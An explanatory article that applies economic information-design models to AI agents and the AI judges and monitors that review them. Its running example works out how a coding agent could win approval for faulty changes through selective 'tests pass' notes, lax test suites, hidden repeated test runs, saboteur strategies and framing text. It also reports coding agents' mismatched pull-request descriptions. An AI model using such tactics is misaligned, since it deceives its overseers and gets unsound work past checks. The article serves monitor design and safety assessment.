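# How AI agents can manipulate AI judges and monitors: models from information design

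## The sender, the judge and the three ways of modelling what passes between them

Information design is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what the other sees. Economists developed it with sellers and prosecutors in mind, but it applies to artificial intelligence with little change, because AI systems now routinely decide whether the work of other AI systems is acceptable. The judge is the system that makes this decision. The sender is the AI agent or human user whose work is under review, and usually knows more about that work than the judge does. A monitor is a judge that watches an agent at work.

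Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 changes to a company's software, of which 300 are sound and 700 are faulty, and the agent knows which are which. It gains from every approval, including approvals of faulty changes. The monitor scores one point for each sound change it approves, one for each faulty change it blocks, and nothing for a mistake. It therefore does best to approve any change that is at least 50% likely to be sound. At exactly 50%, approving and blocking are equally good, and models usually assume that the monitor approves, which favours the sender (here, the agent). A monitor that knew only that 30% of the changes were sound would block all 1,000 and be right about 700, and whether it could do better would depend on what the agent showed it.

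### What AI judges decide, and on whose evidence

Much of the work of AI judges is grading. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark answers to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and then to supply the reward in training. The reward was 1 if GPT-4o marked an answer correct and 0 otherwise. A model trained this way has the same interests as the coding agent above, since the judge's verdict determines its reward. The paper also warns that a weaker judge may mark very long, wrong answers as correct, and so mislead the model in training.

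When there is no answer key, the judge can score against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run of 50 steps in which a Gemini model did all the judging for about $12. The judge can also be small. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge built on a model of 1.7 billion parameters to raise another model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge of 8 billion parameters raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long to judge. At these prices, little stops developers from putting an AI judge almost anywhere.

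Everyday products now use monitors too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's riskier actions before they run, in place of a human who clicks "approve". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this check became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the human figure may be too low, but the gap is very wide.

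Most of what such judges go on comes from the party they are judging. A grader often has nothing but the answer. A code reviewer has the code itself, but working out what 1,000 changes do, line by line, comes close to doing the agent's job again, and the agent is right there with a summary. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, describe the agent's own text as the primary channel through which human reviewers learn about its changes. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted with a written description.)

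To guard against manipulation, Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's prose from what their classifier reads, so that it judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When they put the agent's messages and tool outputs back in, the classifier did worse on their test set of overeager actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. The agent also still chooses the commands that the classifier reads. A designer can limit what the agent conveys to the judge, but the judge needs some information from the agent to decide anything.

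### How a message moves a belief

The state is the fact that the judge has to determine, in this case whether a given change is sound. The judge's prior is the probability it assigns to the state before any message arrives, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Each side also has a payoff, a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. The agent's payoff is the number of approvals, and the monitor's is the number of correct decisions. Having a payoff doesn't imply having desires or feelings, since a payoff may just be the quantity that training has pushed a model to increase.

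Now let the agent attach a note, "tests pass", to some of its changes. It attaches the note to 270 of the 300 sound changes (90%) and to 210 of the 700 unsound ones (30%). A rule of this sort, which gives the probability of each message in each state, is a signalling scheme. A monitor that knows the scheme and sees the note can apply Bayes's rule:

P(sound | note) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

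Counting gives the same answer. Of the 480 changes that carry the note, 270 are sound, so the posterior is above one half and the monitor approves all 480. Only 30 of the 520 changes without the note are sound, so the posterior is about 0.06 and the monitor blocks them.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.3, the same as the prior. This holds for every scheme if the judge knows the scheme and updates correctly, so the sender can spread out the judge's beliefs but cannot raise their average. The sender can also lose approvals by using the favourable signal too often. If the agent put the note on half of the unsound changes, the note would appear on 270 sound and 350 unsound ones, the posterior for changes with the note would drop to 0.44, and the monitor would approve nothing.

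### Commitment and equilibrium

That calculation assumed that the monitor knew the figures of 90% and 30% and that the agent stuck to them. A party has commitment when something binds it in advance to a rule that the other side knows. Without commitment, the agent in the example would add a note to every unsound change that lacked one, because the note wins approval. Soon all 1,000 changes would carry the note, the posterior would return to 0.3, and the monitor would block everything. Judges can have commitment too, for instance when an operator fixes and publishes a monitor's approval rule.

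When nothing binds the parties, theorists look for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own rule, and the judge interprets each message according to how the sender actually uses it. This definition allows some implausible equilibria. In an example from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a buyer ignores everything the salesman reports, so the salesman might as well report nothing useful. Neither gains by changing alone, yet it is hard to believe that a buyer would ignore precise and relevant facts. Milgrom therefore also required the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including those the salesman never makes in equilibrium.

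### Three models of the message

Cheap talk consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that the judge cannot check and that bind nobody. The model goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender observes a number and may say anything about it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the judge can learn. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is an equilibrium when the two sides have common interests, and when their interests are exactly opposed, they do no better than if the messages carried no information. The coding agent and its monitor are somewhere in between, since both want sound changes approved, but cheap talk still gets no changes approved.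 If one phrase won approval more often than another, the agent would use it every time, so all the phrases in use must win approval equally often. But the monitor's belief that a change is sound must average 0.3 across the messages it receives, so at least one phrase leaves that belief below one half and never wins approval, which means that none of the others do either.

The descriptions that agents write for their pull requests are the obvious AI case. Gong and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 wholly or partly mismatched descriptions, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the code did not contain. Their automatic measure is rough (it caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample),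 and a false description may be a mistake rather than a strategy. The descriptions are also not pure cheap talk, because a reviewer can check the code. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others, which is only a correlation but is consistent with reviewers sometimes checking.

Verifiable evidence is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller of apples who may label a box vaguely but not falsely. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. In Milgrom's model, published the same year, a salesman can conceal any of the data about a product but cannot misreport it. In both models, buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, and the seller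 does best to reveal everything. Similarly, if a monitor can reproduce a coding agent's test log, the agent may leave out a failing run but cannot make it look like a pass. Milgrom acknowledged the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something, which may not hold for a monitor that doesn't know how many tests an agent ran.

In Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender commits to a signalling scheme before the state is known. The judge sees both the scheme and the message, updates by Bayes's rule and takes whatever action is best for itself. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The example of the 1,000 code changes has the same structure and numbers. An agent is in the prosecutor's position if it picks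 one test suite for all its changes in advance and the monitor receives every result. Under this model, the note "tests pass" is true, but three in ten unsound changes pass the suite along with nine in ten sound ones. The agent influences the monitor by picking a lax suite, and the best suite for its purposes would win it 600 approvals.

It is less clear whether AI agents have this kind of commitment. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, treat a language model's trained policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each message in each state, as the signalling scheme. They train that policy against a second language model that acts as the judge. Fixed weights bind a sender in a way that a human's intentions do not. But commitment also requires the judge to know the sender's policy, and the judge in their training set-up receives only the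 message, the prior and its own payoffs. A monitor with a long record of an agent's past submissions, and of how each turned out, would come closer to meeting this requirement. So would a platform that made agents register their tests before starting work, much as medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone (one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of realistic commitment).

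Real submissions tend to mix these kinds of message, such as a free-form description alongside a reproducible log from a suite that somebody chose. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk and verifiable evidence at the two ends of a continuum. Bayesian persuasion is still useful when an agent's place on that continuum is unknown. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, so the model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain. This bound assumes that the judge updates correctly. It also doesn't account for framing, which Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, define as a message that is the same in every state and still shifts the judge's starting belief.

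### The sender's advantage and the judge's loss

The sender's advantage is its expected payoff minus what it would get if the judge knew the state. A fully informed monitor would approve only the 300 sound changes, so the agent with the note, which gets 480 approvals, has an advantage of 180. Kamenica and Gentzkow's "gain" instead subtracts what the sender would get if the judge received no information. The monitor would then block everything, so the gain is 480. The informed monitor seems the better baseline for a designer, because the gain also counts approvals of sound changes.

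The judge's loss is the payoff it would get if it knew the state, minus the payoff it actually gets. With the note, the monitor decides correctly on 270 sound and 490 unsound changes, 760 in all, so its loss is 240.

| What reaches the monitor | Approvals | Sender's advantage | Correct decisions | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true state of every change | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nothing, or cheap talk | 0 | −300 | 700 | 300 |
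| The note on 270 sound and 210 unsound changes | 480 | 180 | 760 | 240 |

With these payoffs, the advantage is the number of wrong approvals minus the number of wrong refusals (210 − 30 = 180), and the loss is their sum (210 + 30 = 240). One can therefore fall while the other rises. A designer who cared only about reducing the sender's advantage could have the monitor ignore the agent completely. The monitor would then refuse all 300 sound changes, so the advantage would fall from 180 to −300, but the monitor's loss would rise from 240 to 300. The monitor does worse without the agent's note because it learns something even from a note designed to mislead it.

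Published error rates for monitors measure the same two mistakes. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that the classifier let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. To calculate an advantage or a loss from such rates, one also needs to know the prior, which is how common bad actions are, and how the rates change when the sender adapts. The agents behind those 52 actions were trying too hard to finish a user's task and were not choosing their commands to get past the classifier.

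## Working out what a sender can gain from a judge who reasons correctly

### The best scheme for the coding agent

The coding agent can get more than the 480 approvals it got with the note "tests pass". It should first add the note to the 30 sound changes that lacked it, which brings 30 more approvals and makes the note stronger evidence that a change is sound. It can then add the note to more unsound changes until the monitor is only just willing to approve. At that point, the note is on all 300 sound changes and on 300 unsound ones, so a change with the note is exactly 50% likely to be sound, and the monitor approves all 600. It blocks the other 400, all of which are unsound.

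No scheme gets more changes approved. The monitor approves the changes that carry a given message only if at least half of them are sound, so the agent needs one sound change for every unsound one it gets through, and it has only 300 sound changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same solution for their prosecutor. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent (in the coding example, 300 of the 700 unsound changes). The judge convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

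The monitor gains nothing from this. It is right about 700 changes, the 300 sound ones it approves and the 400 unsound ones it blocks, and it would also be right about 700 if it blocked everything unread. This is because each of the 600 changes it approves has a 50% posterior probability of being sound, so blocking them all would give it the same expected score. Compared with full disclosure, the sender gets 300 more changes approved and the monitor makes 300 more mistakes.

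Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the pattern is general. When an optimal scheme leads the judge to the action the sender likes least, the judge is certain that this action is right. When the scheme leads to an action the sender likes more, the judge is, apart from special cases, indifferent between that action and one that is worse for the sender. An assessor could look for this pattern in a monitor's record, where refusals would almost never be wrong and approvals would be wrong about half the time.

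A real agent would probably stop short of 600, because it may be unsure of the monitor's threshold or of which changes are sound. If it put the note on 301 unsound changes, the posterior would fall just below one half and the agent would lose every approval.

### The general method

The same reasoning works for other judges if one describes a scheme by the posteriors it produces instead of by its messages. Any posteriors that average to the prior will do, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some scheme produces them. To find the probability of a message in a given state, multiply the posterior probability of the state by the frequency of the message, and divide by the prior probability of the state. The agent's best scheme produces a posterior of 0.5 for 60% of changes and 0 for the other 40%, so

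P(note | unsound) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7.

A graph of the sender's payoff against the judge's belief shows which set of posteriors is best for the sender. For the coding agent, the payoff from one change is 0 while the monitor's belief is below one half, and 1 from there upwards. If a scheme splits the prior into two posteriors, the agent's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best scheme uses the line that is highest at the prior. The greatest heights reachable at each prior form the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, or 600 approvals per 1,000 changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender's best payoff equals the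 height of the envelope at the prior, and that the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies above the graph there.

The envelope also gives the maximum number of approvals for other agents. An agent could win 200 approvals per 1,000 changes if 10% of its changes were sound, and 900 if 45% were. From 50% upwards, the monitor approves everything unprompted, so the agent does best to tell it nothing. The sender's advantage over honestly reporting which changes are sound is greatest, at 500 approvals per 1,000, when half of the changes are sound. If the agent in the example improved from 30% sound work to 50%, the monitor would have more to lose from the agent's messages than before.

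The agent gains because of the jump in the graph. If the agent's reward were the monitor's stated probability that a change is sound, the graph would be a straight line and the average reward would be 0.3 under every scheme. But someone usually has to decide whether to merge the change, and most AI judges return one of a few verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when a judge has a finite number of actions, the sender almost always gains if there is any information it would want to share if it had it.

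With more than three states the graph becomes impossible to draw, but a computer can still find the answer. It is enough to consider messages that recommend an action, as long as the judge is willing to follow each recommendation. This last requirement is called obedience. Let x be the number of sound changes that the agent recommends for approval and y the number of unsound ones. The agent's problem is to

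maximise x + y, subject to x ≥ y, 700 − y ≥ 300 − x, 0 ≤ x ≤ 300 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 700.

The first constraint makes the monitor willing to approve when the agent recommends it, and the second makes it willing to block. The solution is x = y = 300. This is a linear programme, since the objective and the constraints are all linear. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the general version, whose unknowns are the joint probabilities π(a, θ) of each recommended action a and state θ. If u is the judge's payoff, obedience requires that, for every a and every alternative a′,

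Σ π(a, θ) [u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)] ≥ 0, summing over the states θ.

Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, whereas even approximating a sender's best payoff from cheap talk is NP-hard (nobody knows a fast method that works in general). An assessor can therefore calculate the upper limit on a sender's gain, which is the solution to a linear programme, more easily than the gain an agent without commitment would actually get.

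### Batches of related changes

So far the agent has handled each change separately. In practice, two changes that call the same faulty function tend to fail together, so a message about one also gives the monitor information about the other. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyses a model that fits this case. The state is a string of n bits, and the judge guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The sender knows the string, sends one message about the whole string, and scores a point for each bit that the judge guesses to be 1. In the paper the sender is an AI system and the judge is a human user, but the mathematics is the same for an AI judge. The coding example is the case n = 1,000, where 1 stands for a sound change and a guess of 1 for an approval.

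Let R0 be the number of bits the judge would expect to get right from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the sender uses its own best scheme, the judge's expected score is at most (n + R0)/2. The sender's message therefore closes at most half the gap between the judge's unaided score and a perfect score of n. Since the judge can expect to get at least half the bits right unaided, the message can raise the judge's expected score by a factor of at most 3/2.

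The proof starts by comparing the two sides' points on a single bit. If the bit is 1, both sides score when the judge guesses 1, and neither does otherwise. If it is 0, exactly one of them scores, whatever the guess. Let R be the judge's expected score, S the sender's, and P the expected number of 1s in the string. Adding up over all the bits gives

R + S ≤ n + P.

To limit R, it is then enough to show that S must be large. Yachbes and Tardos describe a scheme the sender can always use. The sender draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the judge both strings, without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so the judge is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. For a bit with prior probability p of being 1, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)². By being honest, the sender would get p, and the most it could get on any single bit is the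 smaller of 2p and 1. The scheme's probability is always at least halfway between these two values.

Let M be the sum of those upper limits over all the bits. The sender's best scheme does at least as well as the scheme with two strings, so S ≥ (M + P)/2, and therefore

R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2.

M − P equals n − R0, the number of mistakes the judge would expect to make unaided. Substituting this gives a limit of (n + R0)/2, which is 850 in the coding example, where R0 is 700. The same steps give a tighter limit of 790 in this example, because showing two strings would already win the agent 510 approvals.

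If the bits are independent, the judge gains nothing. The sender can apply the best single-change scheme to each bit separately, which gets it M points and leaves the judge with exactly R0. Yachbes and Tardos also cover priors that are close to independence. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, the judge gains at most ηn, or 50 correct decisions out of 1,000 when η is 0.05. This condition is very strict because it must hold for every possible string. The coding example violates this condition if the monitor knows that exactly 300 changes are sound, but the agent still gets its 600 approvals and the monitor still gains nothing.

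Correlation between bits can help the judge because it may prevent the sender from holding every doubtful bit at 50% at once. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior in which only six of the 64 six-bit strings can occur. The judge expects to get 3.1 bits right unaided. If the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities, the sender could get the judge to guess 1 on 5.8 of them, but with this prior it can get at most 5. The judge gains the 0.8 that the sender loses and gets 3.9 right, an improvement by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. One message in this scheme leaves only the strings 100101 and 100110 possible, so the judge is certain of the first four bits, including two zeros that the sender would have preferred to hide. The largest possible factor is between 39/31 and 3/2, and the paper leaves its exact value as an open problem.

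Despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title, these results are only upper bounds on how much a misaligned sender helps the judge. Under independence, the upper bound is zero. The figures are also the most favourable ones for the judge, since the paper assumes that a sender with several schemes that are equally good for it picks the one the judge would prefer. A judge who reasons correctly is guaranteed at least R0, but only because it can always ignore the message. A designer who wants a monitor to do reliably better than R0 has to change the situation, for instance by using several senders or committing the monitor to a stricter rule.

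### Whether an AI agent can commit

Yachbes and Tardos assume, without defending the assumption, that the AI system commits to its scheme and that the user knows the scheme. Arieli and Stewart (2026) divide this assumption into three parts in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. For a coding agent, these would be that the monitor knows which tests the agent ran, that it sees every result, and that the results are genuine. An operator can ensure all three by running the tests in a controlled environment and logging them, but the agent's weights do not ensure any of them.

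Fixed weights keep the agent's policy only partly stable. The same weights can behave differently under a different prompt, so a monitor that has learnt the agent's habits on one project may be wrong about them on another. The next round of training also changes the weights. If developers keep rewarding approvals from a monitor whose rule does not change, training will tend to favour putting the note on everything, as an agent without commitment would.

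The monitor can learn the scheme from a track record, but only slowly. To distinguish a note that is right half the time from one that is right 45% of the time, it would have to find out the true state of roughly 400 changes that carried the note, which makes the gap about two standard errors. By then, the agent could have moved on to a new version.

How much commitment matters depends on the payoffs. Kamenica and Lin prove that, leaving aside coincidences in the payoffs, a sender gains from commitment if and only if its best scheme randomises, sometimes sending different messages in the same state. The coding agent's best scheme does this by putting the note on three in seven unsound changes. If the agent could commit but had to treat all unsound changes alike, it would do best to reveal everything, which would give it 300 approvals and the monitor a perfect score.

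Kamenica and Lin apply this to a school that grades its students. If the school gains from committing to a grading policy, it must also prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are equal in every respect that matters. A similar test for a coding agent would check whether it describes equally faulty changes differently. An honest agent with poor judgement would do this too, so a positive result would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove that the agent was acting strategically.

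They also estimate that, for a judge with two possible actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of payoffs. For a judge with three actions, the share falls to about one in 27. These shares treat every combination as equally likely, which isn't true of real agents' incentives, but they suggest that the coding example is not unusual.

### What cheap talk can still convey

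A graph can also show that cheap talk gains the coding agent nothing. As *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) recounts, Lipnowski and Ravid proved that if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, its best payoff from cheap talk is the height of the quasiconcave envelope at the prior. This envelope is the lowest curve above the graph that never falls and then rises again. It fills in dips but, unlike the concave envelope, does not bridge steps. The coding agent's graph has no dips, so the envelope's height at 0.3 is still 0.

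Cheap talk works better when the graph has a dip. Suppose a judge sends each change to one of two automatic queues if it is at least 80% sure whether the code is front-end or back-end, and to slow human review otherwise. An agent that only wants to avoid the wait does equally well in either queue, so it has no reason to lie about the kind of code it wrote, and the judge can believe it. When cheap talk fails, both sides often miss an outcome they would prefer. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action. In the coding example, both sides would prefer the monitor to approve just the 300 sound changes, but cheap talk cannot produce that outcome.

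The result is different in Crawford and Sobel's setting, where the judge gives a score and the agent wants it to be only a little too high. Let the quality of a change be a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge wants its score to equal θ, and the agent wants it to equal θ + 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual score and the score it wants. If the judge took reports at face value, the agent would add 0.05 to every report. The judge would learn to subtract 0.05, and the agent would then add more.

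In equilibrium, the judge's score is the midpoint of the interval that the agent reports. An agent whose quality lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring scores, or it would rather report the other interval. Its ideal score must therefore lie halfway between them:

θ + 1/20 = (lower score + higher score) / 2.

Dean (2017) derives the intervals from this condition in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias. With three intervals, the lengths are L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4, and they add up to 1 if L = 2/15. Four intervals would add up to more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

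| True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
| 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

The judge's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had only the prior, so cheap talk removes about four fifths of its uncertainty. The intervals are widest at the top of the scale, where the agent's claims are least believable. If the agent rates one change 0.7 and another 0.9, a judge in this equilibrium should give them the same score. The choice of words does not matter, and Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams instead.

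The sender's advantage is negative here. The agent loses the square of its bias plus the judge's squared error, so it would be better off by 0.016 if the judge knew the truth. If it could commit, it would commit to complete honesty, and both sides would gain. Commitment therefore helps the judge a great deal when the sender wants a slightly inflated score, but not at all when the sender wants approval regardless of quality. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a better-aligned agent always reveals more, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that with commitment, bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce what the sender reveals.

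Cheap talk conveys less as the bias grows. With a bias of 1/10 only two intervals remain, and from 1/4 upwards the judge learns nothing. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that an unreliable channel can make cheap talk more informative. In their example the bias is 1/10 and one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. The agents with the worst work choose at random from nearly the whole vocabulary, so a garbled message looks like one of theirs. The judge therefore gives such messages a higher score (0.10 instead of 0.02), which makes those agents willing to separate themselves from the rest. A third interval appears and the judge's error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. That gain is hardly worth engineering, but for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, noise makes some communication possible where there would otherwise be none.

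### When the agent keeps its gain without commitment

The coding agent can win its 600 approvals under much weaker conditions than full commitment. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a judge who cannot see how the sender assigns its messages but can see how often it sends each one. Such a monitor would notice if the agent put the note on all 1,000 changes. The agent could cheat only by swapping, taking the note off one change for each one it added it to. If it values all approvals equally, it gains nothing from a swap, so it may as well follow the original scheme and win all 600 approvals.

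This result depends on the agent being exactly indifferent about which changes get through. In an example from Lin and Liu, 30% of a dealer's cars are good and 70% are bad, and the dealer would rather keep the good ones. Under the optimal scheme the dealer passes 60% of the cars, but could secretly fail the good cars, pass an equal number of bad ones in their place, and still pass 60%. The buyer foresees this and buys nothing. A coding agent that gained even slightly more from unsound approvals, say because it was planting backdoors, would be in the dealer's position, and a monitor that knew this would block everything. If the agent gained slightly more from sound approvals, it would still get all 600 changes through.

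The danger is that the monitor may be mistaken about which kind of agent it faces. A saboteur could put all 600 notes on unsound changes, and the number of notes would look normal. The monitor would approve 600 unsound changes, block all 300 sound ones, and be right only about the remaining 100.

Verifiable evidence can also replace commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the sender need not commit to reporting every result if the judge knows which test the sender chose and the sender cannot fake the results it reports. Arieli and Stewart also let the sender choose and run its tests in private, so the judge does not know how many it ran. They prove that the sender can still achieve its full persuasion payoff under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the judge must have some response to unexpected evidence that is no better for the sender, in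 any state, than the responses the sender gets under the optimal scheme. The second condition always holds if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

In the coding example, suppose the monitor knows that the agent can run a test suite three times on each change, with independent results, and will show a pass if it gets one. For the monitor to approve 600 changes, an unsound change must produce at least one pass with probability 3/7. The suite must therefore pass unsound changes 17% of the time on a single run, compared with 43% for the suite the committed agent could use. If the monitor took a pass on the stricter suite at face value, it would consider the change 72% likely to be sound. Because it knows about the hidden runs, it puts the probability at 50%. The agent still gets its 600 approvals, but cherry-picking gains it nothing extra because the monitor expects it.

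The first condition is fragile. If the agent sometimes has no test to show, the monitor still has to block changes without evidence, or the agent would hide every failure. This also blocks some sound changes. If one change in ten had no tests, 270 sound changes could still get through, and the agent could get at most 540 approvals.

| What holds the agent to its scheme | Approvals | Correct decisions |
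|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 600 | 700 |
| Full commitment, but it must treat all unsound changes alike | 300 | 1,000 |
| The monitor counts the notes, and the agent values all approvals equally | 600 | 700 |
| The monitor counts the notes, and knows that the agent prefers unsound approvals | 0 | 700 |
| Private tests with genuine results, at least one for every change | 600 | 700 |
| Private tests with genuine results, but none for one change in ten | 540 | 700 |
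| Nothing (cheap talk) | 0 | 700 |

The monitor scores 700 in every row except the one where the agent is made to treat similar cases the same way. So in this example, an operator gains little by merely weakening the agent's commitment.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more modest test of whether a judge should trust a scheme: the sender should never do worse by following it than by staying silent. The coding agent's scheme passes, because the judge would block every change if the agent stayed silent. The test matters more when the judge already favors the sender. In their example, a lender would give a small loan to a borrower it knew nothing about, and a credit agency earns 1 for a small loan and 10 for a very large one. Full disclosure would earn the agency 5 on average, but each time it reported a bad borrower, it would lose the small loan it could have had by staying silent. The best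 scheme that passes the test earns it about 3.6. Even under a scheme that passes, a sender may gain by deviating. The coding agent, for example, would still benefit from adding the note to a change that its scheme leaves without one.

Reputation is the remaining substitute for commitment. Arieli and Stewart cite work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet and colleagues in which concern for its reputation lets a sender of cheap talk get close to its full persuasion payoff under some conditions. An AI agent may submit thousands of changes under one name, and operators eventually discover many of the faults, so a reputation could form quickly. But reputation restrains the agent only if later approvals count towards its payoff. If training rewards a model for each task separately, the model loses nothing when a monitor later trusts it less, although its developer has something to lose.

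## Working out what framing adds when the judge does not reason correctly

The limit of 600 approvals holds only if the monitor starts from the right prior and updates it correctly, and a language model may do neither. The monitor may not have the prior of 0.3 stored anywhere. It may instead infer the agent's usual quality from the text around the changes, and the agent may have written some of that text.

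### Combining a frame with a signalling scheme

Dütting and colleagues add one step to Bayesian persuasion. Before the sender learns the state, it picks a frame, such as a general introduction that accompanies every submission. Each frame gives the judge a subjective prior, which may differ from the true one. The sender cannot change which prior a given frame produces, since that depends on the judge. The rest works as before, except that the judge updates correctly from the subjective prior instead of the true one.

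If the agent instead wrote a confident introduction for sound changes and a modest one for the rest, the introduction would carry information and so be part of the signalling scheme.

Suppose the agent opens every submission with a paragraph about its strict engineering standards, and the monitor's prior rises from 0.3 to 0.4. By itself this achieves nothing, because 0.4 is still below one half and the monitor would still block all 1,000 changes. But the agent can now put the note "tests pass" on more unsound changes. If the note is on every sound change and on a fraction q of the unsound ones, the monitor's posterior for a change with the note is

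0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q),

which is at least one half as long as q is at most 2/3. Two thirds of 700 is about 467, so the agent gets about 767 approvals. The monitor is right about the 300 sound changes it approves and the 233 unsound ones it blocks, or about 533 in all.

The monitor would have been right on 700 changes if it had blocked everything without reading it. It did worse by paying attention to the agent, which cannot happen on average to a monitor that has the correct prior and knows the scheme. The framed monitor assigns a 50% probability that a change with the note is sound, but only 39% of those changes are.

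| Monitor's prior after framing | Approvals | Correct decisions | Share of approved changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 600 | 700 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 677 | 623 | 44% |
| 0.40 | 767 | 533 | 39% |
| 0.45 | 873 | 427 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

When the monitor's subjective prior m is at most one half, the agent gets 300 + 700m/(1 − m) approvals. Raising the prior from 0.30 to 0.31 adds about 15 approvals, and raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 adds about 20. All of these extra approvals are mistakes by the monitor.

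An operator who logs the monitor's probabilities may be able to detect this. A correct Bayesian's posteriors average to the true prior, here 0.3. The framed monitor assigns 0.5 to 767 changes and 0 to the other 233, for an average of 0.38. If only 30% of the changes turn out to be sound, something has inflated the monitor's beliefs, but the operator can't tell from the average whether it was a frame or plain overconfidence.

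### What the agent has to work out

The damage depends heavily on whether the agent can choose evidence to suit its frame. Suppose the operator chooses the test suite, and 90% of sound changes and 30% of unsound ones pass. If a monitor knows these rates and its prior that a change is sound is anywhere from 0.25 up to 0.875, it approves exactly the changes that pass. The agent therefore gains nothing if its framing moves that prior from 0.3 to 0.4.

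A laxer suite, which half of the unsound changes pass, is more dangerous. At a prior of 0.3 the monitor approves nothing, but once its prior reaches about 0.36 it approves all 620 changes that pass, and its correct decisions fall from 700 to 620. Dütting and colleagues give a similar example, in which a prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones (the printed version swaps the guilty and the innocent). If the judge's prior for guilt is 0.33, the judge convicts nobody, but at one third the judge convicts about 66% of defendants. The paper proves that if at least one message can occur in every state, and the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the sender's payoff for a fixed scheme is certain to jump at some prior.

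Finding the best frame for a fixed scheme is also NP-hard, even for a sender that can induce any prior. The same prior has to work for every message, and a shift that makes the judge do what the sender wants after one message may have the opposite effect after another. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee a solution within an arbitrarily small error in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the error.

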